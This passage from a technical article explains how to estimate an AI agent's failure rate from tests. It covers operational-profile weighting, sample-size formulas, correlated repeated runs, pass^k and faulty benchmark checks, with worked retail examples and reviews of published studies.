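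This is *importance sampling*, and it also works without classes. If *Q*(*x*) is the probability of task *x* in use, *V*(*x*) its probability in the test, and *F*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimate from *n* tasks is

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *F*(*x*) *Q*(*x*) / *V*(*x*)

The retailer could, for example, give requests with larger refunds or longer messages a higher chance of selection. Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, suggest using importance sampling after a program changes, to concentrate tests on the parts that changed. If its vendor replaced the refund tool, the retailer could likewise sample refund requests more heavily.

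The tester must record *V*(*x*) for every task and give every task that can occur in use some chance of selection. Very small chances are also risky. If only 20 of the 400 tests were order-status questions, each would have a weight of 10. A single failure would then add 2.5 percentage points to the estimate, five times what all order-status questions contribute in actual use.

### Reweighting a vendor's or benchmark's scores

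A buyer can do the same calculation with someone else's results. If the vendor publishes a failure rate for each class, along with the number of tasks behind it, the retailer multiplies each rate by its own share of tasks in that class and adds up the results. It can't do this with an overall score, because a 19% failure rate on a suite with equal numbers from the four classes is consistent with the first retailer's 7.2%, the second's 2.7% and many other figures.

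Reweighting can't supply a failure rate for a class of requests that nobody tested. Suppose the vendor's results cover only order status and simple returns, which contribute 0.5 and 1.2 percentage points to the retailer's total failure rate. The other 20% of requests could add anything from 0 to 20 points, so the total lies between 1.7% and 21.7%. The retailer can narrow this range by running its own test of the largest missing class. If the agent fails on 10 of 50 disputed charges, the range shrinks to between 4.7% and 9.7%, ignoring the uncertainty from testing only 50 cases.

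A class of tasks can also have the same name for the vendor and the buyer but contain different tasks. Reweighting assumes that the agent fails equally often on the vendor's disputed charges and on the buyer's. Suppose the agent fails every dispute involving foreign currency and no others, and these disputes are a fifth of the vendor's but two fifths of the buyer's. The buyer will then see a 40% failure rate on disputes and 10.2% overall, rather than the 7.2% it calculated from the vendor's figures. Public benchmarks carry more of this risk because their designers chose the tasks, the database and the definition of success without any particular buyer in mind.

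The retailer can check the assumption on a small sample of its own tasks, such as 40 disputes. If the vendor's 20% failure rate applies, the agent should fail on about 8, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Sixteen failures would be strong evidence that the vendor's disputes are easier, and the retailer should then replace the vendor's rate with its own. Ten or 11 failures could easily occur by chance, so they wouldn't show whether the vendor's rate applies.

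### When the assumed mix is wrong

All of these estimates except the one from simple random sampling depend on the shares of traffic. Wrong shares distort the result in the same way that a vendor's choice of easy tasks distorts a demonstration. Suppose unusual requests are really 10% of traffic instead of 5%, and order status 45% instead of 50%. The failure rate is then 9.7% instead of 7.2%, a difference of 5% × (50% − 1%), or about 2.5 points. That error is two and a half times the standard error of the optimal sample, and running more tests doesn't reduce it. The error is at most the misplaced share multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates, so wrong shares have little effect on the result for an agent that does about equally well on everything.

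Estimating the shares from a log of only 200 requests adds substantial uncertainty to the total failure rate. The earlier confidence interval for the share of unusual requests, 2.4% to 9.0%, corresponds to a total failure rate between 5.9% and 9.2% if the share of order-status requests changes to compensate. A log of *M* requests adds a standard error of √((Σ *wᵢpᵢ*² − *p*²)/*M*), which is 0.83 percentage points for 200 requests. Combining this with the 0.97 points from the optimal sample, by adding the squares and taking the square root, gives 1.28 points. The result is almost no more precise than a simple random sample of the retailer's requests, which doesn't require knowing the shares.

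The retailer usually has to read a longer log anyway. One procedure that Littlewood and Strigini describe is to draw tasks from the whole profile and discard those from classes that are already full. To find 52 unusual requests, the retailer would have to sort about 1,040 messages. Estimating each class's share from that many messages reduces the combined error to 1.03 points.

In November 2025, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues released HIP-LLM, a statistical model that uses the operational profile to estimate the reliability of language models. It groups tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides these into subdomains. When a subdomain has few test results, the model also uses results from others in the same domain to estimate its reliability. The assessor enters prior beliefs as ranges instead of single values, and the model returns a range of possible reliabilities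 for each set of weights.

One experiment kept the test results fixed and raised the weight of the harder of two reading sets from 10% to 90%. The inferred reliability fell sharply for GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on the easier set and 55.2% on the harder one, but barely moved for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90.0% and 84.0%. Weighting the raw scores gives a drop from 87% to 59% for GPT-4o, as calculated earlier, and from 89% to 85% for Sonnet. A rough estimate of their own task mix would therefore have been enough for buyers of Sonnet but not for buyers of GPT-4o.

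The paper is less dependable on how the models compare overall. It places GPT-4o second of four, but the scores and weights in its own table would put that model last. In a simulation where the true reliability was 58.6%, the researchers deliberately used the wrong weights, basing them on the sizes of the test sets. HIP-LLM and three simpler methods all gave central estimates between 57.1% and 57.5%, so HIP-LLM's more elaborate statistics did not correct for the wrong weights.

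Engineers disagreed in the 1990s about how much profile errors matter. According to Littlewood and Strigini, Musa held that even a rough profile improves reliability more than conventional testing. Some authors expected only small errors in reliability estimates, but Littlewood and Strigini thought there was too little experience for a tester to know beforehand which approximations were safe. They added that the tolerable error depends on the claim, since an inaccuracy that hardly affects a claim of one failure in a thousand could invalidate a claim of one in a million.

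### Whether random or targeted tests make an agent more reliable

Representative tests measure a failure rate, but a developer also wants to lower it. Since the 1980s, researchers have disagreed about whether developers can lower it more with tests drawn at random from expected use or with tests aimed at likely weaknesses.

*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) compared random testing with *partition testing*, which divides the possible inputs into classes and tests some from each. It extended simulations by Duran and Ntafos, in which 32 random tests were as likely to find a failure as 25 tests spread over 25 classes. Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of classes, the failure rates and the number of tests per class, and random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. The gap widened when they made the failure-prone classes less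 likely to be drawn at random. In one such case, partition testing found a failure 71% of the time and random testing 48%.

They concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it puts extra tests where failures are likely. Merely covering every class brings little benefit. Like Littlewood and Strigini, they held that only tests resembling daily use can give confidence in a program's daily performance.

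Finding failures is a poor measure of success, though, as Adams's IBM data showed. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, a paper that Littlewood and Strigini co-wrote, instead compared the failure probability that remains after repairs. They divided a program's failures into regions, each a set of inputs that one repair would fix. If a region causes a failure with probability *qᵢ* per use, and a targeted test hits it with probability *dᵢ*, the expected failure probability after *T* tests is

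- random tests from the operational profile: Σ *qᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*)^*T*
- targeted tests: Σ *qᵢ*(1 − *dᵢ*)^*T*

Targeted tests do better if they are more likely to hit the regions that matter in use. If they keep hitting regions that users almost never reach, they do worse, and the result is what the paper calls the "debugger's nightmare", in which the team finds and repairs one fault after another and users notice no difference.

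The better method can also change during testing. In one of the paper's examples, a program has one region that fails once in 1,000 uses and nineteen that each fail once in 10,000. Targeted tests are good at finding the first region but very unlikely to find the others. After 400 tests, targeted tests leave an expected failure probability of 0.226%, compared with 0.250% for random tests. The two are level at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, the probability is down to 0.07% with random tests but still 0.19% with targeted ones.

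A targeted strategy also has to be very good to be dependable. In another example, the program has one region with a failure probability of 1% and five with 0.1% each, for a total of 1.5%. The developer has six tests and wants to get down to 1%, which requires repairing either the large region or all five small ones. The targeted approach spends one test on each region, and its test of the large region has only a 1% chance of hitting it:

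| Testing method | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|
| Random tests from the operational profile | 5.8% |
| Targeted, certain to hit each small region | 100% |
| Targeted, 70% chance of hitting each small region | 17.6% |
| Targeted, 50% chance of hitting each small region | 4.1% |
| Targeted, certain to hit four small regions, 1% chance for the fifth | 2.0% |

A random test would hit a given small region only once in a thousand tries, so a tester who can hit each one half the time has excellent intuition. That tester will almost certainly find something to repair, but reaches the target less often than someone who tests at random.

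The model assumes that testers notice every failure and that each repair removes exactly one region without causing new failures. But adding a sentence about foreign-currency disputes to an agent's prompt may fix only some of the failures on those disputes and change how the agent handles ordinary returns. Both formulas are therefore probably too optimistic for agents.

Field evidence is scarce. Littlewood and Strigini cite Musa's report of a tenfold drop in customer-reported problems for one product after its developers adopted reliability engineering, including tests based on use. The comparison was with the previous release, not with targeted testing. *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability* (Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2013) treats use-based and targeted testing as complements. Combining them seems sensible for the retailer. At a 7.2% failure rate, 100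 random requests will produce about seven failures to repair, mostly ones that customers meet. Once the agent fails only once in several thousand requests, random tests will rarely find a failure, and the developers will need to search for failures deliberately. They will still need a fresh representative sample to find out whether the repairs worked.

### Rare failures with a high cost

Frankl and colleagues deliberately leave the consequences of failures out of their model. Suppose the retailer's agent shows one customer's order history to another once in 10,000 requests. Four hundred representative tests have a 4% chance of including such a case. Suppose also that an ordinary failure costs the retailer €5 and a disclosure costs €20,000. In 10,000 requests, the 720 ordinary failures would cost €3,600 in total, and the single disclosure would cost more than five times as much.

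Hamlet and Taylor have doubts about partition testing, but they consider it the only way to address catastrophic failures. They suggest deriving the partition's classes from a *fault tree*, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the events that could cause it. Littlewood and Strigini advise setting a stricter requirement for the critical part of the profile, so that this part automatically receives more tests.

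Suppose the retailer's engineers work out that disclosures are likely when two customers have the same name, which happens in 0.2% of requests. They test 200 such requests, and the agent discloses the wrong history in 10 of them. The estimated rate in use is 0.2% × 5%, or 0.01%, with a standard error of 0.003 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 105,000 requests for the same precision. But the estimate covers only disclosures between customers with the same name. If the agent also reveals someone's orders when a shopper mistypes an email address, the 200 tests would miss it, and the true rate would be higher.

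## How many tasks and how many runs are enough

The number of tests a buyer needs depends on the failure rate the buyer wants to rule out. The simplest case is a test in which nothing goes wrong. An agent that fails on a randomly drawn task with probability θ completes *n* such tasks without a failure with probability (1 − θ)^*n*. A flawless result is unlikely when θ is high, so it counts as evidence against a high θ. To rule out a given θ with confidence *C*, the tester makes *n* large enough that an agent with that failure rate would pass at most a fraction 1 − *C* of the time:

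(1 − θ)^*n* ≤ 1 − *C*, so *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − θ)

| Failure rate to rule out | Tasks without a failure, 95% confidence | Tasks without a failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 182 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The same formula gives the upper confidence bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures. At 95% confidence, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, or a little less when *n* is small. After ten tasks without a failure, it is still 26%, even if the buyer drew all ten at random from real use. To meet the 2.5% limit in Zhao's billing example, the buyer would need 119 tasks without a failure.

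Safety engineers use this rule too. The industrial standard IEC 61508 calls for about 300 failure-free demands at 95% confidence for its lowest safety level and 300,000 for its highest, according to a table reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022).

### Allowing some failures

A test that allows no failures rejects many good agents. One that fails on 1% of tasks is well below a 2.5% limit, but has only a 30% chance of completing 119 tasks without a failure. The tester can instead allow up to *f* failures, if *n* is large enough that

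Σ C(*n*, *j*) θ^*j* (1 − θ)^(*n* − *j*) ≤ 1 − *C*, summing over *j* from 0 to *f*

The left side is the chance that an agent with failure rate θ has *f* failures or fewer. For a limit of 2.5% at 95% confidence, this gives:

| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance that an agent with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 30% |
| 1 | 188 | 44% |
| 2 | 250 | 54% |
| 3 | 308 | 63% |
| 5 | 418 | 76% |

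Every row gives the buyer the same protection, because an agent at the 2.5% limit passes at most 5% of the time. The longer tests mainly help the vendor of a good agent, who may be willing to share the cost.

The formula also gives a bound for a test that has already produced failures. If the retailer's agent fails on 29 of 400 tasks drawn by simple random sampling, the estimate is 7.25% and the upper bound is 9.8%. (A stratified sample needs a bound based on its weighted estimate.)

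### A best guess after no failures

An upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, but the observed failure rate of 0% is too optimistic to serve as a best guess. A Bayesian analysis starts from the buyer's beliefs before the test and updates them. If the buyer considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand, the expected failure rate after *n* tasks without a failure is

1 / (*n* + 2)

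Miller and colleagues published this kind of estimate for software in 1992. The estimated chance that the next task fails is 8.3% after ten flawless tasks and 0.8% after 119. On the same assumption, the chance that the next *m* tasks all succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so an agent that completed ten tasks in a demonstration has a 52% chance of completing another ten.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived a similar result for programs that run continuously. An observer who knew almost nothing about a program beforehand, and has seen it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, should give it a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. The chance that it runs for as long again is therefore one half.

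The weak point is the starting belief that all failure rates are equally likely, which means expecting the agent to fail half its tasks. That is too pessimistic for most products on sale. A buyer with good evidence about similar agents could start with a lower expected rate, but has to justify it, because after a short test the choice largely determines the estimate.

Littlewood and Strigini also applied the formula to a developer's record. If all four of a vendor's earlier agents met their requirements, the fifth has a 5/6 chance of doing so. They considered even this sort of figure optimistic, because it assumes the new product is like the old ones.

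### Stopping when the results look good

All these bounds assume that the tester fixed the number of tasks in advance. Suppose the vendor instead checks the results after 119 tasks and stops if there have been no failures. Otherwise, the vendor continues to 188 tasks and stops if there has been at most one failure, then to 250 with at most two, and then to 308 with at most three. An agent with a 2.5% failure rate would pass each of these tests at most 5% of the time, but it has an 11% chance of passing at least one. Checking the results more often would raise that chance further.

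Restarting the count after a failure is worse. Daniels and Tudor say that testers have to start again after any failure or change to the software. That is reasonable when a repair produces a new version, but if the repairs achieve nothing, restarting is like re-recording a demonstration until it goes well. An agent with a constant 2.5% failure rate needs about 774 tasks on average to produce 119 successes in a row, and a vendor who reports only those last 119 will appear to have met the limit.

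A tester who wants to look at the results early can plan for it by splitting the permitted 5% across the looks. With four equal looks, for example, each gets 1.25%, which raises the minimum test from 119 tasks without a failure to 174.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, suggests a looser rule, which is to stop testing once the estimated failure rate has settled. The study gave four language models about 90 safety-related prompts, first three times each and then up to 100 times. For every model, fewer prompts remained free of failures with the additional runs, but the estimated failure rates changed little after 20 to 50 runs per prompt. Stopping at that point saves money when failures are common. But a prompt that causes a failure 2% of the time has a 67% chance of causing none in 20 runs, in which case its estimate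 would appear to have settled at zero.

### The limits of testing

Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, the agent would have to complete 29,956 tasks without a failure. The retailer receives 1,200 requests a week, so that would take 25 weeks of its entire traffic. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take 48 years.

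Aviation researchers faced this problem long before AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods would require impractical amounts of testing for software that lives depend on. Models of how reliability grows during debugging did not remove the need for that testing.

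Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. Civil aircraft were supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By their formula, an observer with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of seeing another billion without one. After a feasible test of 1,000 hours, an engineer could claim a median of a million hours to the next failure only if they had essentially believed that figure before the test. Combining the test with a developer's good record, or with proofs about the design, helped less than Littlewood and Strigini had hoped.

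The requirement was not absurd, since even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini argued that an engineer might meet the requirement but be unable to know it until the aircraft had flown for a very long time.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held, but rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that others had attributed to them. How far testing can go depends on the system and the budget. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and doubt had shifted to whether the simulation and the success check were right. A retailer testing an agent could likewise simulate 30,000 conversations in far less than 25 weeks, but if the simulated shoppers never share a name,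 the test will not reveal whether the agent confuses two customers who do.

Daniels and Tudor object to the statistics more fundamentally. The formulas assume that every run of a program has the same probability of success, like a coin toss. Daniels and Tudor argue that most software doesn't behave this way because it has memory and its surroundings change. They give the example of a program with a counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next use. In another example, a program started on 1 March 2016 that cannot handle leap days would run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020.

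The claim about an average can still be true despite these examples. Leap days make up 0.07% of all days, so a program that fails only then could meet a 2.5% failure limit for tasks drawn from all dates. But every failure would fall on a leap day, and a test run in March would not reveal the problem. An agent that stores notes between conversations could have the same problem as the counter if its notes fill up after six months and each test starts with an empty file. The tester has to sample such states and dates or exclude them from the claim.

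Daniels and Tudor prefer formal proof, for which Tudor's company makes tools. They point out that no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed to the aviation standard failed to implement its requirements. A proof could establish that the retailer's payment tool never refunds more than the order was worth. But a proof needs a specification, and nobody has an equally precise one for the correct answer to every dispute. Littlewood and Strigini also noted in 2011 that claiming one method of assurance leads to fewer accidents than another is itself a claim about probabilities.

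### Repeated runs are not new tasks

The tests so far use each task once. Running a task again takes less work than adding a new one, because the retailer has already collected the message, prepared the records and worked out the right result. But the second run often ends the same way as the first, so it provides less new information than a new task would.

The correlation ρ between runs measures how much less. It is 0 if the outcome of one run reveals nothing about the next run of the same task, and 1 if all runs of a task end alike. With *m* runs per task, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent tests by a factor that statisticians call the *design effect*:

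1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If a tester runs 50 tasks ten times each, and the correlation between runs of the same task is ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 6.4, so the 500 runs are worth about 78 independent tests. More runs of the same tasks would hardly help, because at that correlation 50 tasks can never be worth more than about 83 independent tests (50/0.6). The tester could have got the same precision by running 78 tasks once each.

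Some correlation is unavoidable when a test mixes easy and hard work. If the retailer's agent fails at random within each of the four task classes, the differences between the classes alone make ρ about 0.21. If the agent instead fails on every disputed charge in a foreign currency and on no other disputed charges, ρ rises to 0.57.

Repeating runs can still be the best use of a limited budget. If preparing a task costs *c* times as much as a run, about √(*c*(1 − ρ)/ρ) runs per task give the most precise result for the money. If a task costs €20 to prepare, a run costs €1, and ρ is 0.6, the formula gives 3.7, or about four runs per task. With €1,000, the retailer gets the equivalent of 48 independent tests from one run per task, 60 from four and 52 from ten.

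This calculation doesn't help when an agent passes every run of only a few tasks. Twelve tasks run ten times each give 120 successes, which meets the requirement of 119 for the 2.5% limit only if the runs are independent. If repeated runs of a task always end alike, the retailer has only twelve results, and the upper bound is 22%. A test without failures can't show whether failures repeat, so the retailer can't tell which figure is closer, and the cautious choice is to count tasks rather than runs.

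### Succeeding every time

Repeated runs show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, which single runs can't. The usual measure is pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. It came into use with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customers. If *c* of a task's *n* runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), the share of all sets of *k* runs that contain only successes. For example, four successes in five runs give a pass^4 of 20%.

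Compare two agents that each succeed in half of their runs:

| | Average success | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on half of the tasks, never on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has an even chance on every task | 50% | 6% | 94% |

A shopper who makes one request has the same chance of success with either agent. The consistent agent is easier to manage because its failures are predictable, as with the foreign-currency disputes. The inconsistent agent will eventually fail at every task that is repeated weekly, such as a stock report. The inconsistent agent also looks far better in a recorded demonstration that keeps the best of four takes.

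Pass^*k* measures the chance of completing the same task *k* times in a row, which is easily confused with the chance of completing *k* different tasks in a row. If failures are random within each class of request, the retailer's agent would have an 80% chance of completing the same request four times in a row, but only a 74% chance of completing four different requests. The first figure is higher because most requests are easy, and an easy request stays easy on every attempt.

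Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports a pass^5 of 52% for GPT-5.5, the best of 18 models tested on routine business tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 36%, and three models were close to zero. Under the most generous scoring, GPT-5.5 reached about 60%. If it had a 60% chance of passing each task on every run, its pass^5 would be about 8%, so most of its failures must have recurred on the same tasks. Toloka sells data for training and testing models and chose the tasks itself, so the 52% does not transfer to other businesses. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) extends pass^*k* by repeating the runs with changed wording and deliberate faults in the agent's tools.

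### Nine substances and 267 results

Tunctürk and colleagues, of the universities of Hull and Leeds, show how much difference it makes to count runs as tasks. They tested three agents, each based on a different model, that look up official hazard statements for chemicals. Each agent handled nine substances ten times each, for a total of 270 calls. The researchers excluded three of these calls because of server errors.

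Tunctürk and colleagues first treated all 267 results as independent, while warning that the effective number of tests could be as low as nine. They then repeated the analysis with each substance as a single result:

| System | Failure probability, counting calls | Failure probability, counting substances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.05% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 33.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.2% to 12.6% | 11.9% to 41.8% |
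| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.9% to 37.7% | 32.7% to 56.4% |
| Majority vote of the three, calculated | 3.6% to 6.2% | 4.8% to 40.7% |

The range for GPT-5-mini, which never failed, became about nine times as wide. Qwen's results show why counting calls is misleading here. It failed all ten runs on each of three substances, for a total of 30 failures, and never failed on the other six. On each failing substance, the last seven runs added nothing to what the first three had already suggested. Gemini's seven failures all came from one substance.

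Even the wider ranges, like those for usage shares, allow only for different prior beliefs. They don't account for chance in which substances the researchers tested. The formula for flawless tests gives a similar contrast without any prior beliefs. If GPT-5-mini's 90 successful calls were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3.3%, but with nine successful substances as the sample, the bound is 28%. Strictly, neither bound applies to a chemical company's own list, because the researchers picked the nine substances for convenience.

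The study tested whether three agents that vote are more reliable than one. The vote looked better than Gemini or Qwen alone when counted by call, but no better than GPT-5-mini. When the results were counted by substance, the ranges for the vote and GPT-5-mini overlapped too much to tell which was more reliable.

Dependence between tasks and agents also affected the vote. If Gemini and Qwen had failed independently, both should have failed at once in about three runs, outvoting GPT-5-mini, but this never happened. This is weak evidence that the models make different mistakes, because Gemini failed on one of the seven harder substances and Qwen on three, which left a four in seven chance that their failures would not overlap. The vote produced its only wrong result when a server error removed Gemini and left two agents, one of which omitted a hazard statement. A buyer who tests a voting system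 therefore has to include cases in which one of the voters is missing.

### Fifteen models, run five times

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used two benchmarks to apply their twelve metrics to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. They also used 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in the second, τ-bench, after other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

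Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness where the model allowed it, but results still varied. They also had the agents repeat the tasks with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats. They asked the agents how confident they were and used a language model to check whether the agents had broken any rules.

- **Consistency.** Agents often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the cost of a run varied widely. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
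- **Robustness.** Most agents coped well with faulty tools and changed formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, and by very different amounts depending on the model.
- **Predictability.** In recent models, stated confidence matched the average success rate better. Whether it was higher on the tasks an agent got right than on those it got wrong improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA.
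- **Safety.** Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is bad news for a retailer.

The overall score is the plain average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare but disastrous failure. Over the 24 months of model releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

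That comparison depends partly on how the scores work. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, lists agents with accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their overall reliability runs only from 0.69 to 0.87. Three of the agents on τ-bench show where the difference comes from, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5:

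| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Claude 3 Haiku fails four runs in five and still scores 0.70, because it fails consistently and a fault or a reworded request rarely makes it do worse. An agent that starts this high has little room to improve. About four fifths of the gap between Haiku and GPT-5.5 comes from predictability, which also partly depends on accuracy. The predictability metric is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so an agent that always claims to be certain of success gets a score equal to its accuracy.

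The formula for outcome consistency, (2*p̂* − 1)² averaged over the tasks, is also biased. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if three do. If the agent has an even chance of success on a task, the score should be 0, but it averages 0.2 because five runs cannot split evenly. (An earlier version of the metric erred in the opposite direction, giving 0 to every task whose runs did not all agree.) The published scores describe the runs that took place and somewhat overstate how consistent the agents would be over many more.

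Corrected for this, consistency and accuracy together give the correlation between runs. If *p̄* is the agent's average success rate and *K* the number of runs per task, the expected consistency score is

1 − 4*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/*K*)

Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives an outcome consistency of 0.60 for GPT-5.5 at 62.8% accuracy, which makes ρ about 0.47. For GPT-5.2 on τ-bench, ρ is about 0.73. The 825 runs on GAIA therefore give as much information as roughly 290 independent tests, and the accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The 130 runs on τ-bench give as much information as about 33 independent tests, with a standard error of 8 or 9 points. A difference of a few points between two models on the 26 τ-bench tasks could easily be luck.

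These averages count every task in a benchmark equally, regardless of how often users would meet that kind of task, and the overall score weights its three dimensions equally. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent open to any request has no fixed distribution of requests to weight by. That is true of a general-purpose assistant, but a retailer with a support agent can estimate the distribution from a year of tickets. It could run each request in a sample five times, calculate consistency within each type of task, and weight the types by their share of use.

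The retailer would have to do this for a current model anyway. In late November 2026, the newest models on Princeton's tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable by the tracker's measure. The tracker had no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or anything later.

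## Deciding what counts as a success

A larger sample reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct the error from a success check that passes bad work. Suppose the retailer's test requests perfectly represent real use, but the check passes one in three failed runs. The measured failure rate is then 4.8% instead of 7.2%, whether the retailer tests 400 requests or 40,000.

A check can be lenient because it makes mistakes or because its standard is lower than the buyer's. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified counts an agent's code change as a success if it passes a set of automated tests. In March 2026, METR compared those results with the decisions of maintainers, who choose which changes a project accepts.

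Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve open-source projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and METR did not tell them which changes were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automated ones. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

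The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human changes. The true baseline could be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the model in the example between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke other code or did not fix the problem, so the automated check was wrong to pass them under any definition of success. Whether poor style counts as a failure depends on the buyer. The results were similar when METR also counted changes that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptance, so strictness about the last details doesn't explain the gap.

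METR does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The models it tested are also old by now. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), by Cognition, the maker of Devin, scores newer models on criteria for whether a project could accept their changes. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. This is a weighted score on larger tasks, so it can't be compared with METR's acceptance rates.

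### Faulty checks in both directions

A check can also make an agent look worse than it is. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. One failed correct solutions unless they included a function named "get_annotation". Other tests covered features missing from the task description.

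About 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty, so an agent that did everything right could still lose up to 16 points. But OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes.

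OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others let incomplete work pass. The best models scored 80.3%, so even if they solved every sound task, they must have passed about a third of the broken ones.

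Customer-service benchmarks have similar problems. τ-bench's check of the final database can be lenient, even though Rabanser and colleagues call it unambiguous. On some tasks the agent should refuse a refund, which leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones.

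The retailer can run the same do-nothing agent through its own check before testing a real one. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, includes this test, and the do-nothing agent passed none of 397 tasks. To find correct work that the check marked as a failure, someone has to read the failed runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) attributes a failure to the benchmark only if the agent followed the written policy, the agent reasonably did what the user wanted, and a fault in the task or answer key best explains the result.

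### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Many replies have no database entry to compare with, so testers often use a language model as the judge. Such a judge makes two kinds of error. It passes a fraction *m* of the failed runs (misses) and flags a fraction *a* of the successful ones (false alarms). If the true failure rate is *p*, the observed rate is

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Solving for *p* gives

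*p* = (observed rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *m*)

The formula comes from 1978 research on imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

Suppose the retailer's judge misses 40% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of successes. In 400 representative requests, the agent fails about 29 times. The judge catches 17 of these failures and adds 4 false alarms, for a total of 21, or 5.25%. The correction recovers the true rate:

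(5.25% − 1%) / (1 − 0.01 − 0.40) = 7.2%

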